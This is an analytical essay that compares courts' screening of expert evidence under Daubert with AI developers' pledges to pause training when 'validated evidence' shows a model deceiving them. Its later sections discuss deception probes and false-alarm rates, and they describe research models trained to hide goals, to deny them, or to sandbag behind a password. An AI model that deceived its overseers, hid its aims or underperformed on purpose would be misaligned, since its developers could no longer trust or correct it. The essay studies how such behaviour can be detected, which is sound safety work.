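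Drug law defined an adequate study before any particular drug was in dispute, but AI has no equivalent definition yet. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks* reports that OpenAI wants international standards to provide "shared definitions of high-quality evidence". On November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed in the company's *People must remain in control of the future* that developers demonstrate adequate safeguards before their models cross each of a series of capability thresholds. Developers would first have to show that they can reliably monitor what a model does. On the same day, according to Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'*, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for legislation that would require risk assessments, independent testing and oversight.

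Altman and Brockman's proposal would put the burden of proof on every leading developer. But InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes that it leaves open how the limits would be enforced and what role governments would play. The thresholds would rest partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity figures are hard to compare between laboratories. OpenAI's published figures for its own models come from its internal code, and outsiders cannot check them.

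## Whether strict screening falls equally on both sides

Strict standards of proof should stop bad experts whichever side hired them if they mainly filter out weak evidence, but should help the side that wins when nobody can prove anything if they mainly serve delay. US courts offer the best evidence on which happens, because scholars have counted excluded experts since the Supreme Court's *Daubert* ruling of 1993. Critics say the ruling mainly benefited civil defendants, who in injury cases are usually companies.

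The justices did not intend this result. *The Stricter Standard* (Jurs and DeVito, 2013) recounts that the Court thought its ruling in *Daubert* fitted the federal evidence rules' approach of "relaxing the traditional barriers to opinion testimony". The older general-acceptance test could exclude sound new work. *Daubert* let judges admit such work, which might have helped plaintiffs.

### More challenges, more exclusions

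Dixon and Gill (2002), in *Changes in the Standards for Admitting Expert Evidence in Federal Civil Cases*, first published for the RAND Corporation in 2001, examined a sample of federal trial court opinions from 1980 to 1999. According to the science journalist Janet Raloff, Dixon counted about 20 challenges to expert evidence a year in the early 1980s and nearly 150 a year by the late 1990s, while the number of cases grew by only 30 percent. After the ruling, judges found more of the evidence unreliable and excluded more of it, but the share they excluded later fell. Dixon and Gill took this to mean that both sides had begun to bring better experts, as defenders of screening would hope.

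The fall could also come from lawyers turning clients away when they expect a judge to reject the only available expert. Those clients never appear in court opinions. Some will have had bad claims, and others real injuries that nobody had studied. Dixon also told Badertscher (2002), for *Judges exclude expert testimony*, that the stricter screening might only have coincided with the ruling.

The Federal Judicial Center, the federal courts' research body, surveyed judges directly instead of relying on published opinions. In November 1998, Krafka, Dunn and colleagues mailed a questionnaire to all 619 active federal trial judges, and their report, *Judge and Attorney Experiences, Practices, and Concerns Regarding Expert Testimony* (2002), compares the answers with a similar survey from 1991. Each judge described their most recent civil trial with expert testimony, under instructions not to pick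 an earlier, more interesting one. Raloff reports that 75 percent of the judges in 1991 had admitted all the expert evidence offered in that trial, compared with 59 percent in 1998. Lawyers from the 1998 trials also answered a survey, and a third of them said they now filed more motions to exclude the other side's experts.

The survey covered only cases that reached trial. It missed cases that were dismissed after a judge excluded the plaintiff's only expert, so it probably understates how much the screening tightened. It is still good evidence that judges were excluding more experts, though whose experts they excluded is disputed.

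### Whose experts judges exclude

The evidence scholar D. Michael Risinger thought both sides of the "junk science" debate exaggerated. He began his own count because he realised that he had an opinion on the question but too little evidence for it. For *Navigating Expert Reliability* (2000), he searched for every American judicial opinion that cited *Daubert* between July 1993 and August 1999 and found nearly 1,600. He read all the criminal cases himself, and a research assistant went through half of the civil ones. The table shows the share of challenges that succeeded, by who objected to whose expert.

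| Who objected, and to whose expert | Federal appeals courts | Federal trial courts | State courts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil defendant, to the plaintiff's expert | nearly two-thirds | nearly two-thirds | 40 percent |
| Civil plaintiff, to the defendant's expert | slightly over half | under half | about 40 percent |
| Criminal defendant, to the prosecution's expert | 6 of 67 | 1 of 12, and only in part | 50 of 211 |
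| Prosecution, to the criminal defendant's expert | 44 of 54 | 28 of 42 | about three-quarters of 70 |

In the civil rows the two sides look similar, and in the state courts they look the same. But defendants made nearly 90 percent of the challenges in the federal appeals cases and 82 percent of those in the state cases.

Suppose defendants file 80 of every 100 challenges and each side wins half of its own. Judges then exclude 40 plaintiffs' experts and 10 defendants' experts. Plaintiffs lose four experts for every one that defendants lose, although no judge has favoured anybody. In general, if defendants file a share d of the challenges and win a fraction D of them, and plaintiffs win a fraction P of theirs, the ratio of plaintiffs' losses to defendants' losses is

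(d × D) ÷ [(1 − d) × P]

A study that reports only D and P can therefore find them equal even when the system excludes one side's experts four times as often as the other's.

*Judicial Treatment of Daubert Motions* (Cooper, 2015) examined 2,127 motions in 1,010 private civil cases from 2003 to 2014, covering 91 of the 94 federal trial districts. Defendants filed 71 percent of the motions. They won at least part of what they asked for 50 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent for plaintiffs. Out of every 100 motions, then, judges excluded or limited about 36 plaintiffs' experts and 12 defendants' experts. If defendants had won only as often as plaintiffs, the figures would have been 28 and 12. Most of the imbalance therefore comes from defendants filing more motions, and a smaller part from their higher success rate.

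Rulings from 2006 and 2013 make up more than two-thirds of Cooper's sample, which also leaves out cases that settled before the judge ruled. Breaking the results down by type of case is more informative. In torts, which are mostly injury claims, defendants won at least something in 52 percent of their motions and plaintiffs in 37 percent. In intellectual property cases, where both sides are often companies, the gap disappeared, with defendants winning at least something in 39 percent and plaintiffs in 42 percent. These figures fit both the explanation a critic of *Daubert* would give, that judges are harder on injured people's experts than on companies' experts, and the one a defender would give, that injury claims attract worse science than patent claims do.

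### Why plaintiffs' experts draw more challenges

Because the burden of proof is on the plaintiff, losing an expert hurts a plaintiff far more than a defendant. According to the Federal Judicial Center's manual for judges, plaintiffs who lose their expert on a crucial issue "cannot win", whereas a defendant in the same position can still argue that the plaintiff has not proved the claim.

This difference also affects which motions the parties file. Suppose a plaintiff has a 40 percent chance of winning a $1 million claim. If the defendant gets the plaintiff's only causation expert excluded, the claim fails, which saves the defendant $400,000 on average. If the plaintiff gets the defendant's expert excluded, the plaintiff's chance of winning might rise to 55 percent, which is worth $150,000. If either motion costs $50,000 to prepare and argue, the defendant gains on average by filing when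 the chance of success is better than one in eight, but the plaintiff needs a chance better than one in three.

Win rates are a poor measure of fairness because defendants have more to gain from their motions. They should therefore file many weak motions that plaintiffs wouldn't bother with, which should lower their win rate. If both sides' experts were equally good and judges were even-handed, we would expect plaintiffs to win a larger share of their motions than defendants do. Cooper found the opposite, so his ten-point gap probably understates the real difference. Either plaintiffs' experts are generally weaker or judges are stricter with them.

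Another weakness of Risinger's and Dixon and Gill's figures is that they come from written opinions. A judge who overrules an objection in one sentence from the bench usually leaves no opinion to count, so the figures overrepresent disputes that judges found difficult. They also omit motions that lawyers decided not to file and cases that settled because both sides could guess how the judge would rule.

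Cooper's data also cast some doubt on the idea that losing an expert ends a plaintiff's case. Whether the judge granted or denied the defendant's motion, about 62 percent of cases settled and about 19 percent ended in summary judgment (a ruling without a trial). Among decided cases, plaintiffs won 25 percent when the judge had granted the defendant's motion and 31 percent when the judge had denied it. Losing an expert seemed to matter more for defendants. Plaintiffs won 42 percent of decided cases when the judge had granted their own motion and 29 percent when the judge had denied it.

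The burden of proof would lead one to expect otherwise, but Cooper's averages combine very different events. Half of the defendants' successful motions excluded only part of the expert's testimony. Many plaintiffs had other experts. In contract cases most experts testify about how much money is owed, so excluding one has little effect on the question of who was at fault. The manual's warning applies to a plaintiff who loses the only expert on something he has to prove. Judging by Cooper's numbers, this seems to happen to a minority of the plaintiffs who lose a motion, though he did not count them separately.

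Screening also costs money, even for a plaintiff whose expert passes. Margaret Berger, a law professor, told Raloff that a pre-trial review can resemble the trial, and she feared that only wealthy plaintiffs or large groups suing together could afford both. Her fear looks exaggerated for the ordinary case, since judges held a hearing on only 16 percent of the motions in Cooper's sample. Delay is a more common burden, because the typical motion came almost two years into the lawsuit and judges took four months on average to rule on it.

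### What defendants do when they can choose

Defendants sometimes get to choose which court's rules apply, and their choice suggests which rules they think will help them. When the parties come from different states, a defendant sued in state court can often move the case to federal court. State injury law still governs the claim, but the federal rules of evidence replace the state's. After 1993, a defendant in a state that kept the general-acceptance test could therefore get the *Daubert* standard by moving the case.

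In 2005, Edward Cheng and Albert Yoon were the first to use removals to federal court to test whether defendants think *Daubert* is stricter. If they do, they should have removed more cases from general-acceptance states after 1993, and fewer once a state adopted *Daubert* itself. Cheng and Yoon compared states that switched with states that did not, found no significant difference in removals, and concluded that a state's choice of test "makes no difference in practice".

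Jurs and DeVito repeated the analysis with about four million cases from 1990 to 2000 and found both predicted changes. Removals from general-acceptance states rose after the federal courts adopted *Daubert*, and they fell back after a state adopted it too. Jurs and DeVito used the same data as Cheng and Yoon, and after checking the earlier calculation they report that Cheng and Yoon had miscounted removals and included cases that obscured the result. In Connecticut, which Cheng and Yoon had studied first, Jurs and DeVito found that removals did fall after the state changed its test. They concede that the effect is small, which partly explains why Cheng and Yoon found nothing nationally.

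The fall in removals is the more persuasive half of their evidence. Defendants may like federal courts for many reasons, including the judges and juries, but none of those changed when a state court adopted *Daubert*. But a state that adopts it may also be making other changes that companies welcome, which would make its own courts more attractive too. Removals also reflect only what defence lawyers believe about the rule, which may not be how judges apply it.

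Companies have also acted on the belief outside the courtroom. In April 2015, the Civil Justice Reform Group (2015) submitted a letter in which a group of companies that operated or sold products in New Jersey asked the state's courts to adopt the federal approach. New Jersey's supreme court adopted the *Daubert* factors for civil cases in 2018, but not for criminal cases until 2023. Plaintiffs seem to hold the same belief. Victor Schwartz, the top lawyer of the American Tort Reform Association, a business-backed group, told Badertscher that plaintiffs had responded to *Daubert* by trying to keep their cases in state courts with looser standards.

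If *Daubert* drives out bad experts, lawyers in states that adopt it should start hiring people with better qualifications. In *Does Anyone Get Stopped at the Gate?*, Helland and Klick studied a large set of state lawsuits and found very little evidence that adopting *Daubert* changed the observable characteristics of the experts whom the parties retained. Judges may still have excluded some experts for their methods, as courts did with the Bendectin families' experts, who looked impressive on paper.

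Cheng and Yoon offered an explanation that would reconcile most of these findings. They thought *Daubert* mattered less for its list of criteria than for making judges everywhere aware of bad science. If so, judges in states with the older test would have become stricter too, and comparing the two groups of states would show little difference. Dixon's counts and the judges' survey would still show a real change, because they compare the periods before and after the ruling. Risinger's state cases also fit this explanation. In the six years after *Daubert*, 240 civil opinions from state courts cited the ruling, though it bound no state court and many kept their own tests.

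### One study at a time

In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), the Supreme Court considered a case in which no single study proved the plaintiff's point. Robert Joiner, an electrician in Georgia, had worked for years with transformers whose fluid was contaminated with PCBs, a group of toxic chemicals. He developed lung cancer at 37. He had smoked, and he claimed that the PCBs had brought on the disease sooner. His experts relied on tests in mice and on four studies of people.

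The trial judge excluded the experts' testimony, and the Supreme Court agreed that he was entitled to. The Court reviewed the studies individually. Researchers had injected infant mice with massive doses of PCBs, and the mice had developed a different cancer. In one study of workers, the researchers had declined to attribute the deaths to PCBs. In a second, the increase in lung cancer was not statistically significant. A third did not mention PCBs, and the people in the fourth had also been exposed to other suspected carcinogens. The Court held that there was "too great an analytical gap" between the data and the experts' opinion.

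Justice Stevens disagreed with this part of the ruling. Joiner's experts had said that they weighed all the studies together, and Stevens saw nothing unscientific in that, since the Environmental Protection Agency assesses risks the same way. The difference can be large. Suppose four independent studies of equal size each find an increase in risk that chance alone would produce one time in ten. None of them passes the usual test, which allows one time in twenty. Each result lies 1.28 standard errors above zero, a standard error being the typical size of a chance fluctuation. To combine them, a statistician adds the four figures and divides by the square root of four:

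(4 × 1.28) ÷ 2 = 2.56

Chance alone would produce a combined result that high only about once in 190 tries. A judge who examined the four studies separately would find that each one fails, even though together they are quite strong evidence.

The sum is valid only if the studies do not share a flaw and nobody has left out studies that found nothing. Joiner's four studies were probably too different and too weak for such a calculation. Judges can also examine the evidence as a whole without being lenient. Doing so in the Bendectin litigation would have given the same answer, because the human studies outweighed all the other evidence.

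In practice many judges have assessed each piece of evidence separately. Raloff reports that the philosopher Carl Cranor reviewed all 64 federal toxic-injury cases since *Daubert* in which the court had mentioned reports on individual patients, and found that judges rejected testimony based on such reports in 36. According to Berger, some judges treat all animal studies as irrelevant. The International Agency for Research on Cancer, by contrast, has classed nearly half of its "probable" human carcinogens on the strength of animal studies, often with supporting laboratory work. Some of this difference is legitimate, because the agency classifies hazards while a court must decide whether a chemical made a particular person ill. Judges have differed, though, and in 2011 a federal appeals court in Boston overturned the exclusion of a toxicologist who had weighed several kinds of evidence to link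 benzene to a rare leukaemia.

This practice is also harder on the side that has to prove something. A plaintiff must build an argument from many pieces, while the defendant only has to find a fault in each one. Sheila Jasanoff, who studies science and law at Harvard, told Raloff that judges tend to assume the decisive evidence exists somewhere. They may overlook reasons it does not, such as a company keeping its workers' exposure records from outside researchers.

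*Joiner* also changed how appeals courts review rulings on experts. The appeals court had reviewed the exclusion of Joiner's experts especially strictly, partly because the evidence rules favour admitting testimony. The Supreme Court held that appeals judges must give trial judges the same broad latitude whether they admit or exclude an expert. Although this treats both rulings equally, it removed a protection that plaintiffs had used more than defendants had, because exclusions fall mostly on plaintiffs and are more likely than admissions to end the case.

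### Prosecutors and their experts

The burden of proof alone does not explain which side strict screening hurts more. Prosecutors must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, a much higher standard than a civil plaintiff faces, and they often depend on laboratory experts, yet they fare well in Risinger's table. Criminal defendants who challenged the prosecution's experts in federal appeals courts lost 61 times out of 67. Appeals courts overturned only one conviction because the prosecution's method was too unreliable, and that method was a portable breath test. Defendants won an outright new trial over the exclusion of their own expert only once, and that expert was a witness on the weaknesses of handwriting comparison.

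Risinger did not claim that this proves bias. Prosecutors may simply bring better experts than civil plaintiffs do. Appeals courts defer to trial judges, and the prosecution cannot appeal an acquittal, so cases it lost at trial never reach them. Defence lawyers also made few challenges. He found only 12 in six years of federal trial court opinions, against 42 by the government. The state figures suggest that prosecutors do lose when defence lawyers challenge weak evidence. The prosecution lost about a quarter of the state challenges, and many of those losses involved a few disputed kinds of evidence, such as early DNA tests, roadside eye tests for drunkenness, and psychologists' claims that a child's behaviour proved abuse.

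Since then, scientific reviews have given more reason to doubt that the prosecution's evidence was better. In 2009 the National Research Council reported that many forensic techniques had never been properly validated. In 2016 a panel of presidential science advisers found that bite mark comparison fell far short of scientific standards. By then DNA tests had cleared many prisoners whom such techniques had helped to convict.

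In *The Myth of the Reliability Test* (2018), Garrett and Fabricant searched criminal rulings in states that had adopted the federal rule's wording on reliability, as revised in 2000, for signs that judges had taken it into account. More than 850 rulings referred to reliability standards, but only 229 quoted the rule and discussed its reliability requirements even minimally. Judges seldom mentioned error rates. They usually admitted the evidence because earlier courts had done so or because the expert was well qualified. In 34 of the 229 cases the courts upheld the exclusion of a defence expert, and in 16 they ruled that a prosecution expert should have been excluded.

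Fabricant is a senior lawyer at the Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted people, so he is not neutral. The comparison of 34 with 16 also means little by itself, because Garrett and Fabricant do not relate it to the number of challenges each side made. They are more convincing on what the judges wrote. In 2015 a federal judge handling a wrongly convicted man's civil rights suit noted a 63 percent error rate for bite-mark comparison and doubted that such evidence would be admissible under the federal rule. Four months later a Florida criminal court, presented with the same error rate, admitted bite-mark evidence under a state rule with the same wording. It held that the lack of studies was "not an accurate indicator" of reliability, because bite-mark analysis was a matter of comparison.

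Joiner had four studies of people and lost because none was good enough. In Florida the prosecution had almost no studies, and the court did not think it needed them. Strictness therefore probably doesn't depend only on the quality of the evidence. But the two cases don't prove that it depends on which side offers the evidence, because familiarity could also explain the difference. Florida courts had accepted bite mark evidence since 1984, while most claims that a chemical caused an illness are new to the judge who hears them. Judges seem to be strictest about evidence they have not seen before, which helps prosecutors because they have used the same techniques for decades.

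Judges are poorly equipped to break the habit. In a 2001 survey of 400 state judges, Sophia Gatowski and her colleagues found that many did not understand error rates or what makes a hypothesis testable. A judge who lacks that understanding can tell that evidence is unfamiliar more easily than that it is bad.

A few courts have been stricter with prosecution experts. In 2017 a North Carolina appeals court held that a fingerprint examiner should not have testified to a match when she could cite only her "training and experience" to support it. The court still upheld the conviction because it thought the other evidence was sufficient. A civil plaintiff who loses an expert seldom has that much other evidence.

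### The 2023 amendment

Both camps complained that judges were not applying the federal rule. Companies thought that judges let too many plaintiffs' experts through, and forensic reformers thought the same of prosecutors' experts. Silverman's paper for the Institute for Legal Reform (2021) argued that some judges had "flipped the burden of proof" by presuming that experts should be heard. Lawyers for Civil Justice, a group that represents companies and their lawyers, reviewed all of the more than 1,000 federal rulings on expert testimony from 2020 and concluded that courts applied the rule inconsistently, as the Federalist Society reported in *New Study Supports Federal Expert Evidence Rule Reform*. On the forensic side, Garrett and Fabricant wrote their article for a 2017 symposium sponsored by the committee in charge of the federal evidence rules.

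The amendment took effect on December 1, 2023. The rule now states explicitly that the side offering an expert must show that the testimony more likely than not meets each requirement. It also requires the expert's opinion to reflect a reliable application of the method to the facts. In a note on the change, the committee criticised courts that had left such questions to juries and urged forensic experts not to claim complete certainty. The amendment does not include the more specific statement Garrett and Fabricant had asked for, that earlier rulings cannot stand in for proof of reliability.

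The new wording is formally as neutral as the old, but two prominent appeals court rulings that applied it in 2025 both went against the side with the burden of proof. In May a court ordered a new trial on damages in a patent case that Google had lost, because the patent owner's expert had misread the contracts on which he based his figures. In August another court upheld the exclusion of a plaintiff's expert in a lawsuit over the weedkiller Roundup, and held that the rule contains no presumption in favour of admitting experts. That month, however, a third court reinstated the plaintiffs' expert in a suit over gas emissions from a Union Carbide plant. In February 2026 the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) urged the Supreme Court to take up Union Carbide's appeal. The foundation notes in its brief that it also filed briefs in the Court's three main cases on experts, including *Daubert* and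 *Joiner*.

These are only three rulings, and the large counts of cases all stop well before the amendment. New counts should include how many motions each side filed as well as how many it won. If judges now hold prosecutors to the explicit burden too, the gap between civil and criminal cases should narrow.

### Did *Daubert* mainly benefit civil defendants?

The claim is fair for civil cases in the sense that defendants bring most of the challenges and plaintiffs lose most of the experts. Cooper's ratio of three to one is the best estimate, and the removal figures suggest that defendants know where they have the advantage. The counts do not show that judges hold plaintiffs to a stricter standard, since most of the imbalance comes from defendants filing more motions and the rest might come from plaintiffs having weaker experts. The claim is too narrow to describe the whole legal system,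 because courts let prosecutors use evidence that the same rule, read consistently, would probably have excluded.

None of the researchers checked the excluded experts' claims against later science, so their counts cannot show how often the screening was right. The courts were right about Bendectin, but a case in which the expert was excluded because nobody had yet done the necessary study would look the same in the data.

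## How a validation requirement could keep a commitment from ever binding

A judge who excludes an expert has to say so in a ruling, which an appeals court can review. When evidence falls short of the validation bar in a conditional commitment, no one has to issue a ruling. The promise stays on the developer's website and work on the model continues. Outsiders see no sign that anything has happened, and they would see the same thing if no evidence could ever meet the bar.

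The developer in the earlier example promised to pause training "if validated evidence shows that a model is deceiving us", and its probe then flagged its newest model. If its managers mean to keep the promise, they now have to decide what "validated" requires. There are at least seven ways they could end up with a requirement that nobody can meet, or that can be met only when it is too late. A careful scientist could defend most of them.

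### Near-certainty about a rare fault

Suppose the managers want an alarm to be right 95 percent of the time before they act on it. Whether any probe can achieve that depends partly on how common misalignment is. Let 2 percent of models like this one be misaligned, and let the probe flag 90 percent of misaligned models and 5 percent of sound ones. Among 1,000 models, 20 are misaligned, and the probe flags 18 of them. It also flags 49 of the 980 sound ones. Only 18 of the 67 alarms are right, or 27 percent. In general, if q is the share of models that are misaligned, s the share of those that the probe flags, and f its false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are right is

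qs ÷ [qs + (1 − q)f]

An alarm raises the probability that a model is misaligned more than thirteenfold, from 2 percent to 27 percent, though 27 percent would still disappoint most managers. Sound models outnumber misaligned ones by 49 to 1, so a few false alarms per hundred sound models are enough to outnumber the real alarms. The probe's false-alarm rate has to fall to about 0.1 percent before 95 percent of its alarms are right, whether it catches 90 percent of misaligned models or all of them.

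The developer must then show that the false-alarm rate is that low. If the true rate is f, the chance of seeing no false alarm among n sound models is (1 − f)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5 percent when n is about 3 ÷ f, so the developer would need about 3,100 models that researchers know to be sound, with no false alarms among them. One false alarm would raise the number to about 4,900. No such set of frontier models exists, and nobody has confirmed that any frontier model is sound.

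A developer can collect thousands of honest conversations in an afternoon, but three thousand conversations with the same model are closer to one test of the probe than to three thousand. If the model has a harmless habit that triggers the probe, that habit will trigger it again and again.

Moving the probe's cutoff doesn't solve the problem either, because a stricter cutoff also misses more deception. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) had AI agents carry out everyday tasks under pressure in simulated email, shopping and payment apps, and trained probes to spot the runs in which an agent misled the user. One probe caught 56.8 percent of those runs at a 2 percent false-alarm rate on honest runs, and 18.9 percent at a 1 percent rate. They call the experiment preliminary. If the developer's probe caught only 20 percent of misaligned models, its false-alarm rate would have to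 be about 0.02 percent, and showing that would require testing some 14,000 sound models.

An honest developer could easily end up here, because scientists are used to 95 percent and few people would work out how many models it implies. Comparing the harm from each kind of error gives a much lower bar. If missing a misaligned model is ten times as bad as pausing needlessly, a 9 percent probability of misalignment justifies a pause, and a flag from the probe could establish that probability even if the probe also flagged as many as 18 percent of sound models. Testing it on fifteen sound models without a false alarm would be enough to show that its false alarm rate is no higher than that.

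All these numbers depend on the 2 percent, which is a guess. At 0.2 percent, the 95 percent rule would require more than 31,000 sound models. A manager who trusts the company's training methods will naturally guess low and so set a higher bar without meaning to.

### Confirmed cases, and models built to misbehave

A developer's managers may ask to see a deception probe work on real cases, meaning models that turned out to be deceiving their developers, just as a hospital would want a cancer test tried on patients with cancer. But somebody has to confirm that each case is real by a method that people already accept. That method is to look at behaviour, and the developer wanted a probe because behaviour is poor evidence about a model that hides its aims. The cases that people can confirm without the probe are therefore the ones where they need it least.

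In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), all at Google DeepMind, conclude that researchers lack the confidently labelled examples needed to validate a detector of strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to create a false belief in order to achieve something. A misleading act may be a reflex. A dog may whine at the door when it doesn't need to go out because whining has got it into the garden before, without any idea of what its owner believes. A model trained to give wrong answers to users called Alice may be like the dog. A model may also be playing a part, since many experiments get models to lie by putting them in a fictional scenario. Prompts can also change what a model believes, so a statement that contradicts its earlier answers may still be honest.

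Some models write out their reasoning before they answer. When a model writes that it intends to deceive, researchers can label its answer deceptive with fair confidence. But validating a probe on such cases shows only that it catches deception a person could have read, not whether it would catch a model that kept its intention out of the text.

Smith and his co-authors claim that nobody can yet test whether detectors work on real cases, not that detectors will fail on them. They hold that evidence of a detector's value must come before costly steps, such as pausing deployment or investigating more deeply. This is an honest form of the demand for validation, and it is persuasive about pausing. It is less persuasive about investigating, because a needless investigation costs little, and without investigations nobody will find the real cases needed to test detectors.

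Researchers have responded by creating their own cases of misalignment. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) gives the usual reason, which is that the truth about naturally occurring misalignment is often unknown. Researchers instead train a model to have a particular fault, so they know what the fault is. They call such a model a "model organism", after the mice and fruit flies used in biology.

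The most encouraging recent result comes from *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026). Two models both denied having a certain hidden goal, but only one was telling the truth, and nobody could have identified the lie from the visible text. The researchers' probe flagged 94 percent of the lies and 3 percent of the honest denials. An earlier study had found probes ineffective in the same setting. The researchers trained the new probe on a collection of about 163,000 examples, which they believe is the largest of its kind but describe as largely artificial. If those two rates held for whole models and 2 percent of models were misaligned, 39 percent of alarms would be correct, which is far above the 9 percent threshold for a pause and far below 95 percent.

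Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report weaker results in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 models to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret preference for Russia's interests, and to avoid admitting it. An AI investigator examined each model and made ten guesses. With ordinary chat alone, it found the behaviour in 35.5 percent of attempts. The best extra tool, a second model that generated varied prompts, raised that to 58 percent. Tools that read or alter a model's internal computations helped on some models and made things worse on others. On the type of model that was hardest to audit, the average success rate across all tools was 22.2 percent. One tool, which pushes a model's internal state towards honesty, often made models confess to misalignment they did not have.

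Every model in that benchmark has a planted behaviour, and the investigator only has to identify it, so the benchmark doesn't measure a false-alarm rate. Sheshadri and colleagues also left in place any quirks the original model had. Even an unmodified copy could have those quirks, so researchers would not know it to be sound.

An exercise at the UK AI Security Institute did include sound models. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team prepared five models, two of which had learned to underperform on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. The team could also give any model odd but harmless habits, such as overusing double negatives, to mislead its opponents. The other team had 160 person-hours to find the underperformers. It classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one underperformer and wrongly flagging all three sound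 models. Its probes pointed to the right answer on one model but also gave false alarms on the harmless habits.

The testers did badly, but this result doesn't establish an error rate. The trial round and the final together used ten models, six of them sound. Even if the testers had raised no false alarms on those six, that would show only that the false-alarm rate is below about 39 percent. Taylor and colleagues also point out that their models came from people trying to fool the testers, and may be harder to catch than models that go wrong by accident.

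Critics of test models usually make the opposite complaint, that the faults are too easy to find. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), Julian Minder and colleagues studied 33 such models and found that training on one narrow subject leaves easily readable marks inside a model. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) says it is unclear whether a tool that succeeds on implanted behaviours will also work on behaviours that arise naturally.

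Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested this worry in *The Model Organism Lottery*. They used seven training methods to put the same harmless quirks, such as a fixation on submarines, into small models, and adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. How well a tool found the quirk still depended heavily on the training method. The method closest to ordinary training often produced the models that were hardest to interpret. One tool succeeded 41.1 percent of the time on the altered models, but 16.3 percent of the time on new models trained to imitate them. They conclude that current test models are doubtful stand-ins for real ones.

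Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found a different distortion. Training a fault into a model can damage its other abilities, so they reran two of the tools on 19 models from the *Lottery* collection to see whether that mattered. One tool, which translates a model's intermediate numbers into words, worked better on models that had stayed closer to the original. By that measure, crude test models make a tool look worse than it is. Wang, Bau and Wallace recommend training on pairs of better and worse answers, then blending the result partway back towards the original model.

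Researchers agree that today's test models are unrepresentative but disagree about whether they make the tools look better than they are. A manager could justifiably reject a success because the test model was too easy and a failure because it was too contrived. The requirement becomes possible to meet if managers say beforehand which test models they will accept. Szablewski and colleagues suggest something similar, testing every tool on models made in many different ways and giving little weight to any single model.

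### A new model every three months

Suppose the managers agree on a set of test models, and validating the probe for the company's newest model takes nine months. If the company releases a model every three months, it will have released three more by the time the probe is validated.

Anthropic has released its Opus models at about that pace. Claude Opus 4 came out in May 2025, Opus 4.1 in August, Opus 4.5 in November and Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Someone who began a nine-month validation of Opus 4 the day it was released would have finished in late February 2026, after three newer Opus models had come out. A second validation, begun when Opus 4.6 came out, would have lasted until November, and Anthropic had released Opus 5.5 by October.

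Even when validation takes less time than the gap between models, it can leave the current model without a valid probe most of the time. If validation takes V months and a new model appears every R months, the company has a valid probe for its current model for a fraction (R − V) ÷ R of the time, and never if V is at least R. With a new model every three months and a two-month validation, the current model has no valid probe for two months out of three.

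Developers do have a good reason to repeat validation, though. When Szablewski and colleagues switched to a different base model, the ranking of training methods often changed, and they warn that a tool validated on one base model needs further testing on others. They also found that shuffling the training data made little difference, although they checked this with only one quirk. A developer might therefore carry the old validation over to a minor update and repeat it for a new base model. Staff would never finish if they repeated it for every release, but if they never repeat it, they may be relying on a probe that has stopped working.

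Nine months is also partly a choice. The detectives in the British exercise had 240 person-hours for the final game, about six weeks of one person's time, after preparing most of their methods.

### Five reasonable tests

The managers may not want to rely on a single measurement. They could require a peer-reviewed account of the method, a replication by an outside laboratory, a false-alarm rate below an agreed figure, better results than simpler methods give, and an explanation of what in the model the probe responds to. Requiring all five would be stricter than the *Daubert* ruling, which also named five factors but has judges weigh them, with no single one decisive.

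If a good probe has a 70 percent chance of passing each of five independent tests, it passes all five 17 percent of the time. The strict rule does benefit the managers, because it also keeps out worthless probes, such as one that passes each test 30 percent of the time.

| Rule | Good probe passes | Worthless probe passes |
|---|---|---|
| All five tests | 17% | 0.2% |
| At least four | 53% | 3% |
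| At least three | 84% | 16% |

Requiring a probe to pass at least four of the five tests, instead of all five, triples the chance of accepting a good one, and a worthless one still gets through only 3 percent of the time. Someone who fears false alarms most might still require all five. If the tests largely measure the same quality, a probe that passes one will usually pass the others. A good probe's chance of passing all five then rises towards 70 percent, but the extra tests add little.

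Two reasonable tests can give different results for the same tool. Sheshadri and colleagues found that tools that did well on their own often failed to help the investigator. In some runs the investigator ignored the tool, and in others the tool's output misled it. So a tool can pass a test of whether it finds the right signs but fail a test of whether it leads an investigator to the right answer.

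To win outright in the British exercise, detectives had to put the probability of underperformance at 90 percent or more for every underperforming model and at 50 percent or less for every sound one, and back each accusation with evidence that a referee found clear. A team that judged each model correctly 80 percent of the time would get all five right only about a third of the time, even before the referee assessed its evidence.

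In a company, lists of validation requirements tend to grow. The lawyers want peer review, the security team wants replication, and the researchers want an explanation. Each department can defend its own requirement, but no one is responsible for estimating the chance that all of them will be met.

### Four weak signs

Evidence of misalignment will probably arrive in pieces. Suppose staff think there is a 1 percent chance that a model is misaligned, and then find four signs: a high probe score, an odd test result, an entry in an incident log, and answers that change when the model has reason to think nobody is watching. Each sign is three times as likely if the model is misaligned as if it is aligned.

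A 1 percent chance is odds of 1 to 99. If each independent sign triples the odds, four signs raise them to 81 to 99, a probability of 45 percent. If staff judge each sign alone, the odds never rise above 3 to 99, or about 3 percent. With a threshold of 9 percent, they would dismiss all four signs, even though the combined probability is five times the threshold. The Supreme Court also considered Robert Joiner's four studies one at a time.

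A validation requirement can keep a commitment from ever binding without anyone intending it. For example, the probe score goes to the interpretability team, the test result to the evaluation team and the log entry to security. Each team correctly reports that its own finding is weak evidence and ends its inquiry, so nobody considers the three findings together.

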